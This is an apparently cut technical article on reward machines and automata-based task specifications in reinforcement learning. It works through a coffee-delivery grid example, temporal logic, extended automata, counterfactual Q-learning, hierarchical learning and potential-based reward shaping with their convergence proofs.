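# Reward machines and automata-based task specifications for learning agents

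## What a reward machine is

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that defines the reward for a learning agent. At every step it reads which events are true in the agent's environment, changes state according to fixed rules and outputs a numerical reward. Its current state records how far the task has progressed, so the same action can earn different rewards at different stages of a task. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea. Reward machines belong to a wider family of methods in which a person specifies a task formally, for example as an automaton or a temporal logic formula, and a program derives the reward from it.

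Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, guided by numerical reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reward Machines* that somebody has to program the rule that determines the reward, even for a robot in the real world, and that this program already contains the programmer's idea of the task. The rule is usually treated as part of the environment and hidden from the agent. A reward machine expresses the programmer's idea in a form that people and programs can inspect and that agents can use to learn faster.

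### Reinforcement learning in brief

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The running example in this literature is a simulated office. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) lay it out as a grid of 12 by 9 squares in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. The state is the agent's square, and the actions are up, down, left and right. The agent always moves in the intended direction unless a wall blocks it, in which case it stays where it is. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

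A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. In an MDP, what happens next does not depend on the past once the current state is known, so some policy that depends only on the current state does as well as any policy that also depends on the history.

The agent aims to maximise the expected discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with the reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the fourth action contributes 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the return at the start. On the tenth action it would contribute only about 0.39, so discounting favours short routes.

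Q-learning is a simple method for finding an optimal policy without knowing the transition probabilities. The learner keeps a table with one entry q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After each real step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves the entry a little towards what it has just seen:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

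Here α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally takes a random one to explore. The table converges to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from steps generated by any policy.

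### Why fetching coffee needs memory

Suppose an agent has to bring coffee to the office. In the grid of Parac and colleagues, one coffee machine is at (3, 6) and the office is at (4, 4). An agent that starts at (4, 6) can finish in four moves: left to the coffee machine, right again, then down twice into the office. It should receive a reward of 1 on the last move. An agent that skips the coffee and walks down twice makes the same last move, from (4, 5) to (4, 4), but should earn nothing. An ordinary reward function has to assign one number to that move, so it can't be right for both runs. A reward that depends on what happened earlier, as this one does, is called non-Markovian.

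The policy has the same problem as the reward. In the successful run, the agent visits (4, 6) twice and has to go left the first time and down the second. No fixed rule from squares to actions can do that. A randomised rule would eventually complete the task by wandering.

Adding a small reward for reaching the coffee machine creates a new problem, because the agent can collect it over and over. Alechina and Logan (2025), in *Reward Machines and Norms*, describe a simulated boat race in which the agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction and loses a little for moving backwards. The agent learned to shuttle back and forth over a single tile and made no progress around the course.

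A better fix is to record in the state whether the agent has already collected coffee. The reward is then Markovian again, which shows that the problem lies in how the designer described the state. Adding one such fact by hand is easy, but for longer tasks, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove warned in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that extending the state well takes "considerable cleverness", especially when the designer wants to keep the number of states small.

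Programmers often store the extra fact in the reward code. In the talk *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, McIlraith (2021) showed such a program for the task of visiting four marked squares, A, B, C and D, in order. A global variable, "count", starts at 0, rises by one at each correct square, and returns to 0 at D, where the function gives a reward of 1. The agent sees the reward but not the counter. McIlraith then drew the same program as a reward machine with four states in a ring, one for each value of the counter.

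### The formal definition

A reward machine reads propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about the environment at one step, rather than the environment state itself. For the office these are "coffee", "mail", "office", "decoration" and the four marked squares, each true when the agent is on a square of that kind. A labelling function L(s, a, s′) takes a step in the environment and returns the set of propositions true at that step, called the label. On the grid this function only looks up the square the agent has entered, but on a robot it might be an image classifier, whose labels can be wrong.

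Given a set of propositions, Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where

- U is a finite set of machine states and u₀, one of them, is the initial state;
- F is a finite set of terminal states, separate from U, which may be empty if the task never ends;
- δᵤ is the transition function, which takes a machine state and a label and gives the next machine state;
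- δᵣ is the reward function, which takes a machine state and a label and gives a number.

In the general version, δᵣ gives a reward function over environment steps instead of a number, so the reward can also depend on things that no proposition covers, such as how much energy an action used. The simple version is enough for the office example.

The running task adds fragile decorations to the building in the coffee errand. The agent breaks a decoration if it steps on it, and it must deliver coffee without breaking any. The machine for this task needs two ordinary states, u₀ for "no coffee yet" and u₁ for "coffee collected", and two terminal states, here called "done" and "failed".

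| Machine state | Label | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | neither coffee nor decoration | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee and no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | failed | 0 |
| u₁ | neither office nor decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | office and no decoration | done | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | failed | 0 |

The proposition "coffee" is true only on the step when the agent enters the coffee square. The move from u₀ to u₁ keeps a record of that event after "coffee" becomes false again, and the task requires no other memory.

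### A successful run and a failed one

The successful run is the four-move route described earlier. For the failed run, suppose a decoration stands on (4, 7), just above the starting square, and the agent runs into it after collecting the coffee.

| Run | Action | New square | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | left | (3, 6) | coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| | right | (4, 6) | empty | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
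| | down | (4, 5) | empty | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| | down | (4, 4) | office | u₁ → done | 1 |
| Failure | left | (3, 6) | coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| | right | (4, 6) | empty | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| | up | (4, 7) | decoration | u₁ → failed | 0 |

The failed run ends there, so the agent can no longer earn the reward. In a third run, the agent walks straight down to the office without coffee. The last label is "office", which has no effect in u₀, so the machine stays in that state and the reward is 0. The agent can still go back for the coffee.

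### Why the reward becomes Markovian again

If the learner observes both the environment state s and the machine state u, the pairs (s, u) form an ordinary MDP, called the product MDP. When action a leads from s to s′, the labelling function gives the label L(s, a, s′). This label and u determine the next machine state, through δᵤ, and the reward, through δᵣ, so neither depends on earlier steps. The pair (s, u) leads to (s′, u′) with probability p(s′ | s, a) if δᵤ gives u′ as the next machine state, and with probability 0 otherwise. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy over pairs has the same expected return in the product MDP as in the original environment with the machine attached.

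The move that caused the problem, down from (4, 5), now has two entries. It earns 0 from ((4, 5), u₀) and 1 from ((4, 5), u₁). The starting square also has two entries, so the policy can go left at ((4, 6), u₀) and down at ((4, 6), u₁).

Q-learning needs one change, which is that the table has an entry q(s, u, a) for every pair and action:

q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α [ r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a) ]

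When the machine reaches a terminal state, the term with the maximum drops out. The convergence result for Q-learning still applies because the product is an MDP, but the table is larger. The office has 108 squares, which make 216 pairs of square and machine state while the coffee task is under way, and a machine with ten states would make 1,080. In this basic form, the agent needs access to the machine's current state but not to its rules.

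### Where success and failure sit in the machine

Most tasks combine achievement conditions, which must become true at some time, with safety conditions, which must hold at every step. In the coffee task, the achievement conditions are collecting coffee and then reaching the office. They label the transitions that lead forward, from u₀ to u₁ and from u₁ to "done". The safety condition is that the agent never breaks a decoration. Every ordinary state has a transition to "failed" for violations of this condition, because breaking a decoration ends the task at any stage. A reader can check that the machine forbids breaking decorations throughout by confirming that each ordinary state has this transition.

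The table also has to cover cases that an English sentence leaves open, such as an office square that contains a decoration. In the 2018 version of the coffee machine, Toro Icarte and colleagues gave "office" priority, so the agent would be rewarded. The later version requires "office and no decoration", so the same step would count as failure. No square in the grid has both labels, so the difference has no effect there, but it could in another building.

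The designer must also decide how to penalize failure. In the coffee machine, breaking a decoration carries no penalty beyond the lost chance of delivery, so an agent that breaks one scores the same as an agent that wanders the corridors forever. Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 2*, suggest a negative reward for a violation, for instance −∞. This separates the two cases, but if every route carries some small risk of a violation, a reward of −∞ gives every attempt an expected return of −∞, and careful policies can no longer be distinguished from careless ones.

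A reward function that gives a penalty for every bad state cannot always replace the machine for a safety condition. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*. The agent must reach a goal without ever entering a bad state, and it has two actions. The first always passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The second usually reaches the goal without entering a bad state, but with probability p the agent enters one and stays there for ever. The first action never satisfies the task and the second does so with probability 1 − p, so the second is better whenever p is below 1.

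With a reward of 1 for the goal and γ = 0.8, any penalty above 0.16 makes the second action optimal if p is 0.1, but no penalty does if p is 0.3. An agent that is stuck receives the penalty at every step, which with discounting adds up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 penalties. A 0.3 chance of this gives 1.5 penalties on average, compared with one for the first action, so raising the penalty only widens the gap in favour of the first action, which is the wrong one. Rewarding the agent for entering bad states would technically restore the right order, as Littman and colleagues remark, but it is not a solution to rely on. A reward machine avoids the problem because the first bad state moves it to "failed" and later ones change nothing. The first action is then worth 0, and the second has a positive value for every p below 1.

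### Stating the task in temporal logic

A reward machine describes a task stage by stage, while linear temporal logic (LTL) describes it in a single formula about the whole sequence of steps. LTL adds four main operators to "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). The letters below follow *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014); other authors write ◇ for F, □ for G and ○ for X. The examples for G and X come from McIlraith.

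| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F φ, "eventually" | φ is true now or at some later step | F office: the agent reaches the office |
| G φ, "always" | φ is true now and at every later step | G ¬(vacuum ∧ sleeping): never vacuum while someone is asleep |
| X φ, "next" | φ is true at the next step | F (key ∧ X open): at some step the agent holds the key, and one step later the door is open |
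| φ U ψ, "until" | ψ becomes true at some step, and φ is true at every step before it | ¬decoration U office: no decoration breaks on the way to the office |

An achievement condition is typically written with F (eventually) and a safety condition with G (always). Nesting operators can specify order, so F (coffee ∧ F office) means coffee first and the office afterwards. Littman and colleagues show that many standard test problems can each be written in one line. Driving an underpowered car up a hill is F goal, and balancing a pole is G ¬dropped. Picking up a taxi passenger and delivering them is F (pickup ∧ F delivery), and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is F G upright.

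The coffee task with decorations comes out as

¬decoration U (coffee ∧ (¬decoration U office))

and on a grid where no square carries two labels this describes exactly the runs that end in "done". A more obvious formula would be G ¬decoration ∧ F (coffee ∧ F office). It agrees with the machine if the run stops at delivery. If the agent carries on moving around the building, though, the second formula also protects the decorations after the coffee has arrived, and the first does not. Differences like this are easy to miss in a formula and rather easier to see in a machine, where one only has to ask what happens after "done".

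A formula is only true or false of a run, but a reward machine outputs a number at every step, so converting a formula into a reward machine requires adding rewards. Software first turns the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs satisfying it. Alechina and Logan then assign a reward to each transition: 0 if it does not end the task, a positive number such as 1 if it leads to an accepting end state, and a negative number if it leads to an end state that signals a violation. They use a variant of LTL for finite runs, which suits tasks that end.

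### Where the idea came from

The idea of adding memory to the state predates the term "reward machine". In *Transfer of Learning by Composing Solutions of Elemental Sequential Tasks*, Singh (1992) studied composite tasks, each an ordered list of simpler ones, such as "visit A, then C" in a room of 8 by 8 squares. Singh noted that a composite task is not Markovian in the environment state alone, and imagined a device that detects and records when the agent first completes each simple task. Formally, the device adds one bit per simple task to the state. The agent had to discover the list from reward that came only at the end.

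Bacchus and colleagues replaced the hand-made device with an algorithm. In their coffee example, an agent earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone had asked for it beforehand. They attached rewards to formulas in a backward-looking temporal logic, with operators such as "previously", "once" and "since", reasoning that an agent should earn reward for what has already happened. Their algorithm works out which facts about the past each formula depends on and adds them to the state to build an equivalent MDP. In a toy case with two propositions, where the reward requires one to be true now and the other to have been true two steps ago, the number of states grows from four to twelve. They addressed planning with known probabilities, not learning.

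Between 2014 and 2017, several groups used temporal logic to specify tasks for learning agents. Sadigh and colleagues translated an LTL formula into an automaton, formed its product with the environment, and assigned positive rewards to product states the agent should keep revisiting and negative rewards to those it should eventually leave for good. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, instead used the degree to which a run satisfies a formula as the reward. In one of their demonstrations, a Baxter robot learned to place toast. Littman and colleagues gave the temporal operators a chance of expiring at each step, so that "always" means "for a random, finite time". This makes such tasks easier to learn from limited data.

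All of these start from a task description and generate the reward from it. In 2018 Toro Icarte and colleagues instead let the programmer write the reward directly as an automaton, without starting from logic. The automaton can give different rewards for different behaviours rather than only marking success. Their original machine had no terminal states. When the agent broke a decoration, the machine moved to an ordinary state that it could never leave and where every reward was 0. A later version added terminal states, and Parac and colleagues also name one accepting state for success and one rejecting state for failure that the agent cannot undo.

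## Proofs about finite tasks: what a machine can express and which learning methods stay optimal

Because a reward machine is a finite automaton with rewards attached, researchers can prove a good deal about it. For tasks that end, such as delivering coffee, they have proved which rewards a machine can describe and which learning methods reach an optimal policy.

### What a finite number of states can record

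The general version of a reward machine outputs reward functions instead of numbers. It needs only one state to express any Markovian reward, because it can output the ordinary reward function r(s, a, s′) at every step.

Additional states let the machine distinguish between histories. Toro Icarte and colleagues state that the reward may depend on the history only through which regular expressions, from a finite set, the history matches. A regular expression is a pattern built from single symbols by putting them in sequence, offering a choice between them, or repeating them any number of times. A successful coffee run matches the pattern of any number of steps with neither coffee nor decoration, then a step with coffee, then any number of steps with neither office nor decoration, then a step with office. Finite automata recognise exactly the sets of sequences that regular expressions describe,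 including those for tasks with loops, if-then rules and subtasks that the agent may finish in any order.

A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it can't count without limit. Suppose the agent may visit square A any number of times and must then visit square C exactly as many times. A machine with ten states can't check this. Visiting A from 0 to 10 times gives eleven cases, so at least two of them, say three visits and seven, must leave the machine in the same state. From then on it gives the same rewards in both cases, so if it rewards three visits to C after three to A, it also rewards three after seven. A machine with more states has the same problem at larger counts. If the designer knows that the count never exceeds some limit, a machine with a state for each count works, but it grows with the limit.

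Ordinary machines also can't produce noisy rewards. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a machine gives a reward of 1 for bringing gold to a market and 1.1 for bringing platinum. Its outputs are fixed numbers, so it can't reproduce rewards that vary randomly around those amounts.

### From a formula to a machine

A designer who prefers logic can write a formula and let a program build the machine. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, describe the procedure for several formal languages, including finite-trace LTL, the variant of LTL for runs that end. They write the coffee task as

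G ¬decoration ∧ F (coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G (coffee → G (office ↔ final))

where → means "if … then", ↔ means "exactly when", and "final" is true only at the last step of the run. The first two parts are familiar: never break a decoration, and get coffee and then reach the office. The last part is there because the reward arrives whenever the run so far satisfies the formula. Without it, a run that has delivered the coffee would go on satisfying the formula at every later step, and the agent would collect the reward again each time.

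In the automaton that the program builds from this formula, each state stands for what the rest of the run still has to do.

| Automaton state | What the rest of the run must do | Transitions out |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ | everything in the formula | coffee → u₁; decoration → failed |
| u₁ | avoid decorations, and be in the office at the last step but not before | office → done; decoration → failed |
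| done | nothing, if the run ends here | any further step → failed |
| failed | nothing can satisfy the formula now | none |

The only accepting state is "done", so the transition into it gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0. On a grid where no square has two labels, the resulting machine gives the same rewards as the hand-written coffee machine.

Camacho and colleagues prove that the machine and the formula assign the same reward to every history, because the automaton is in an accepting state exactly when the history so far satisfies the formula. If the designer supplies several formulas, each with its own reward, the program runs their automata side by side and adds up the rewards. The numbers of states multiply, so three formulas with four-state automata can produce a machine with 64 states.

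Building a single automaton can also take a lot of computation, because in the worst case its size grows double-exponentially with the formula's length n, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Camacho and colleagues report that existing tools nevertheless work well in practice. Finite-trace LTL can't describe everything that an automaton can check. For example, it can't describe whether an event has happened an even number of times, which a two-state machine can check. Regular expressions don't have this limit, and Camacho and colleagues translate them to machines in the same way.

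### Counters, stacks and clocks

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) gets past the limit on counting by attaching counters to the machine. A transition can depend on whether each counter is zero, and it can raise or lower a counter by a fixed whole number. In the paper's example, a square on a grid shows the letter A until the agent has visited it N times, and then shows B. The agent isn't told N in advance. After seeing B, it must visit a square marked C exactly N times. The automaton needs only two ordinary states, u₀ and u₁. In u₀, each A adds 1 to the counter, and B moves the automaton to u₁, where each C subtracts 1. When the counter is back at zero, the automaton gives a reward of 1 and stops.

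An automaton with two counters can simulate any computer program, so in principle it can distinguish any histories that a program can. However, the states of the product MDP must then include the counter values. Bester and colleagues limit the length of a run, which bounds the counters and keeps the product finite. Under that limit, an ordinary reward machine with enough states could express the same tasks, so the practical advantage of counters is a shorter description. In one of their office tasks, the agent must collect an unknown amount of mail, make one coffee per item and deliver everything. Their automaton has three non-terminal states and two counters however much mail there is, while the equivalent reward machine needs a separate state for each combination of stage and counts.

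A stack, which is a list that the machine can change only at the top, suits tasks in which the agent has to retrace its steps. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maze in which the agent must find a treasure and return by the same path. On the way in, the machine puts each move on the stack. On the way out, it checks that each move is the opposite of the top entry and removes that entry. An agent that went right, right and up has to return down, left and left. Pushdown reward machines can express more than automata with one counter and less than automata with two.

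After ten moves into the maze, the stack could hold any of 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences, and a policy that reads the whole stack needs separate table entries for each. On the way out, though, the top entry alone determines the next move, so a policy that sees only that entry has five cases to distinguish, one for each direction and one for an empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues prove that a policy that sees only the top k entries can do as well as one that reads the whole stack if situations that differ only below those entries have the same value and the same best actions. This condition is stricter than necessary. The maze fails it when rewards are discounted, because a longer path to the same square means a longer way back and a lower value, even though the best move is the same.

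*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) extends reward machines with clocks, so that a taxi task can set a deadline of 14 time units for picking up the passenger. The agent can also choose to wait before it acts. If the clocks count in whole units, the product stays finite, because all values above the largest number in the machine's rules have the same effect. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) handles counting differently, by building reward machines on a monitoring language that has its own memory.

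Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces propositions with inequalities, such as "the position is within 1 unit of the target", and its operators can carry time limits, so F[0,1] φ means that φ becomes true within one time unit. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, keep an ordinary reward machine and use STL formulas as its events. They argue that compiling a whole specification tends to produce large automata that hide the original task. But their labelling function depends on a stretch of history instead of a single step, so the environment state and machine state together may no longer determine what happens next. They favour short formulas for this reason and add to the agent's observations a measure of how strongly recent behaviour satisfies each one. They don't prove that learning converges under these conditions.

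Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, compile the STL formula itself into a reward machine. In their example, the agent must reach the region between positions 3 and 5 and, whenever it leaves, return within one time unit. Each departure needs its own clock, so the machine keeps a list of clocks and divides a total weight of 1 among the conditions it is tracking. The reward at each step is 0.1 times the weight in accepting states. To favour policies with a safety margin, the machine treats positions near the edge as partly outside the region.

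Their sample run shows the effect. At position 3.1, the machine counts the agent as 60% inside and 40% outside. Half of the outside share, 0.2, goes to a new entry with its clock at zero, and the machine gives a reward of 0.08. At position 5.0, exactly on the edge, half of the weight in that entry moves to an accepting state and the other half stays pending. The machine also opens another entry and gives a reward of 0.07. At 3.8, the agent is well inside the region, but the older clock has reached 1.2, so the 0.1 of weight still pending fails permanently. The machine gives a reward of 0.09 and can never give the full 0.1 again. The agent was inside the region at all three steps and did not violate the formula, so it lost reward only for going close to the edge.

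With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 0.1 at every step adds up to 1. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. The reverse doesn't hold, as the sample run shows. The list of clocks also has a fixed capacity, and the machine discards weight when the list is full. If a formula requires many clocks at once, a return of 1 may therefore be impossible under any policy.

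### Counterfactual experience

Q-learning on the product MDP updates only one entry, q(s, u, a), after each step. An agent that has often walked to the office without coffee therefore learns nothing from those walks about how to get there with coffee.

Toro Icarte and colleagues fix this with a method they call counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM. The learner knows the machine's rules, so after each real step it can work out what would have happened in every other machine state. For each machine state ū, the label L(s, a, s′) gives a next machine state ū′ = δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)) and a reward r̄ = δᵣ(ū, L(s, a, s′)). The learner then updates one entry for each ū:

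q(s, ū, a) ← q(s, ū, a) + α [ r̄ + γ max q(s′, ū′, a′) − q(s, ū, a) ]

As before, the term with the maximum drops out when ū′ is terminal.

Suppose the table starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The agent walks from (4, 6) straight down into the office without coffee. On the last move, from (4, 5), the label is "office". The machine is in u₀, so it stays there and gives no reward. In u₁, the same label would have led to "done" and a reward of 1, so CRM raises q((4, 5), u₁, down) from 0 to 0.5. If the agent takes the same walk again, the move from (4, 6) to (4, 5) raises q((4, 6), u₁, down) to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the last move raises q((4, 5), u₁, down) to 0.75. The agent has never held coffee, but its table already contains the end of the delivery route. When it reaches the coffee machine at (3, 6), it only has to learn to step right, back to (4, 6).

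Tabular CRM converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as Q-learning. The standard convergence proof for Q-learning requires the next state in each update to be sampled from the true transition probabilities. Counterfactual examples meet this requirement because the machine state does not affect the environment, so p(s′ | s, a) is the same whether or not the machine has registered the coffee. The real s′ is therefore a valid sample for every ū, and the machine's rules determine the next machine state and reward exactly. CRM also makes it easier to keep trying every action in every state, as the proof requires, because trying an action once on a square updates the entries for all machine states.

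The argument fails if progress in the task changes how the environment behaves. For example, a robot might move more slowly when it carries a full cup, even though the environment state doesn't include the cup. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) deals with environments whose transition probabilities change between phases. In these environments, a step is a valid sample only for automaton states in the same phase. If the agent predicts the wrong phase, it updates every automaton state in the predicted phase with a sample from the wrong probabilities.

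QRM, or Q-learning for reward machines, is an earlier version of the same idea. It keeps a separate table qᵤ for each machine state u and updates all of them after every step:

qᵤ(s, a) ← qᵤ(s, a) + α [ δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)) + γ max qᵤ′(s′, a′) − qᵤ(s, a) ]

Here u′ is the machine state that follows u under the label, and qᵤ′ is its table. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved in 2018 that each of these updates is an ordinary Q-learning update on the product MDP, so QRM converges too. With tables, QRM and CRM are the same method, because the separate tables are slices of the large one. They differ when neural networks replace the tables, because QRM needs a network for each machine state and CRM needs only one.

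Both methods perform one update per machine state at each step. For counting automata, Bester and colleagues extend CRM to every combination of machine state and counter values, and the convergence proof still applies. However, the number of updates grows quickly, and three machine states and two counters with ten possible values each require 300 updates per step.

### Hierarchical learning and the nearest coffee

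Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) learns a separate policy, called an option, to bring about each of the machine's transitions, such as the one from u₀ to u₁. A high-level policy chooses which option to use next. If the agent has to fetch both coffee and mail, this policy can learn to start with whichever is closer.

The option for getting from machine state u to machine state w has its own table, which the learner updates after every real step:

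q[u→w](s, a) ← q[u→w](s, a) + α [ r̄ + b + γ max q[u→w](s′, a′) − q[u→w](s, a) ]

The reward r̄ is what the machine would pay in u. The extra term b is a bonus if the step takes the machine from u to w, a penalty if it takes the machine to some other state, and 0 if the machine stays in u. The maximum drops out as soon as the machine leaves u, because the option ends there. Suppose an option starts in (s, u) and ends k steps later in (s′, u′), after collecting a discounted reward of R. The high-level policy then updates a table of its own:

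Q(s, u, w) ← Q(s, u, w) + α [ R + γᵏ max Q(s′, u′, w′) − Q(s, u, w) ]

The maximum here runs over the options available in u′.

HRM can settle on a worse policy because each option is trained without regard to what happens after its own transition. Suppose a building has two coffee machines. One is two moves from the agent and ten from the office, and the other is four moves from the agent and three from the office. The best plan is to use the second machine and deliver on the seventh move, for a return of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. But the coffee option ends when the agent gets coffee. With a bonus of 1 at that point, the option's return is 0.9 for the nearer machine and only 0.9³, or about 0.73, for the farther one, so it learns to go to the nearer one. The agent then delivers on the twelfth move, for a return of about 0.31.

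More training doesn't help, because the high-level policy has only one option for getting coffee and can't choose between the two coffee machines. A designer could create two options by giving each coffee machine its own proposition and its own reward machine state, but this requires knowing about the problem in advance.

### Reward shaping from the machine

The reward machine for the coffee task gives no reward until the agent delivers the coffee, so an agent that has just started learning gets little guidance. Adding intermediate rewards, known as reward shaping, can help, but the agent may then collect them repeatedly instead of finishing the task, as in the simulated boat race.

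Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the learner receives

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in place of r. What the agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential, it loses again when it goes back, so shuttling back and forth brings no profit.

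The proof, as Klassen (2016) presents it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, starts from the equation that the optimal values q* satisfy in any MDP, where E is the average over possible next states:

q*(s, a) = E [ r + γ max q*(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E [ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

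This is the same equation for the shaped reward, with q* − Φ in place of q*. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

For a simple reward machine, a program can calculate the potentials. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can pick any label it wants. They start with v(u) = 0 everywhere and repeat the following update, called value iteration, until the values stop changing:

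v(u) ← max over labels σ of [ δᵣ(u, σ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, σ)) ]

With γ = 0.9, u₁ has value 1 because the right label completes the task immediately. u₀ is one step further from completion, so its value is 0.9. The terminal states, "done" and "failed", have value 0. The potential is the negative of the value, so it is −0.9 for u₀, −1 for u₁ and 0 for both terminal states.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
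|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ → u₀ | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| u₀ → u₁ (coffee) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u₀ → failed (decoration) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| u₁ → u₁ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| u₁ → done (office) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| u₁ → failed (decoration) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Breaking a decoration before getting coffee now pays 0.9, which looks like a serious mistake. To see why it is harmless, write Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on for the potentials at successive steps of a run and add up the discounted shaping terms:

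(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + …

After n steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to −Φ₀ + γⁿΦₙ because all the potentials in between cancel. Φₙ is 0 if the run has ended in a terminal state, and γⁿΦₙ shrinks to 0 on an endless run. Every run that starts in u₀ therefore receives the same total from shaping, −Φ₀ = 0.9.

| Run | Discounted shaping terms | Sum | Original return | Shaped return |
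|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break a decoration on the first move | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wander for ever without coffee | 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.0729 + … | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Get coffee first, break a decoration on the third move | 0 + 0.09 + 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Get coffee first, deliver on the fourth move | 0 + 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 1.629 |

An agent that breaks a decoration gets its 0.9 immediately, and one that wanders gets the same total over time. Delivering the coffee is better than either by 0.729, as it was before shaping.

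The cancellation works only if the potential is zero wherever a run ends. Many training programs stop a run after a fixed number of steps. If the learner treats this cutoff as the end of the run but still uses the potential of u₀ there, an agent that wanders for ten steps collects only about 0.59, and breaking a decoration becomes a better choice than wandering. The zero requirement also rules out the obvious fix of giving "failed" a lower potential than "done".

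The minus sign in the potential is a design choice. In his slides, Klassen suggests using an estimate of the value itself, without the minus sign. Breaking a decoration before getting coffee would then give a shaping reward of −0.9, and the shaping terms would sum to −0.9 on every run. The choice of sign affects the course of learning but not the optimal policy. Wiewiora (2003) proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as adding Φ(s) to every entry of the initial table. Toro Icarte and colleagues start their tables at 2 in the grid experiments, so their negative potentials are equivalent to starting at 1.1 in u₀ and 1 in u₁. These are much closer to the true values, which never exceed 0.9 in u₀ and 1 in u₁.

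### What the proofs assume

All of these results assume correct labels. If the labelling function returns "office" at the door of a storeroom, Q-learning and CRM still converge, but the agent learns to deliver coffee to the storeroom.

They also assume that the machine describes the intended task. "Optimal" means optimal for the rewards that the machine outputs. Compiling the machine from a formula guarantees that the machine matches the formula, but somebody still has to check that the formula describes the task its author intended.

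The convergence theorems apply to tables with a separate entry for every combination of environment state, machine state and action. Camacho and colleagues note that Q-learning with a neural network has no such guarantee and can even diverge. With a table, the methods converge only in the limit, and the theorems don't bound the number of steps needed for a good enough policy. They also require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, including the ones that break decorations, so they don't guarantee that it avoids failures during training.

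## Proofs about endless tasks: temporal logic, reward and the limits of guarantees

The coffee task ends when the agent delivers the coffee, but a cleaning robot may have to keep returning to its charger and stay off the stairs for as long as it runs. Even if it has done well so far, it could still fall down the stairs later. Researchers therefore judge such tasks over infinite runs and seek the policy most likely to satisfy the task's temporal logic formula. The proofs are less encouraging than for tasks that end. Discounted reward can rank policies in the wrong order, and for most formulas no fixed amount of training guarantees a good policy.

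### Automata that read endless runs

An ordinary finite automaton accepts or rejects a run based on the state it ends in. An endless run has no last state, so acceptance has to depend on which transitions occur infinitely often. The formula G F charger means that the robot visits the charger infinitely often, because at every step another visit is still to come. The formula F G clean means that from some step on, the room is always clean.

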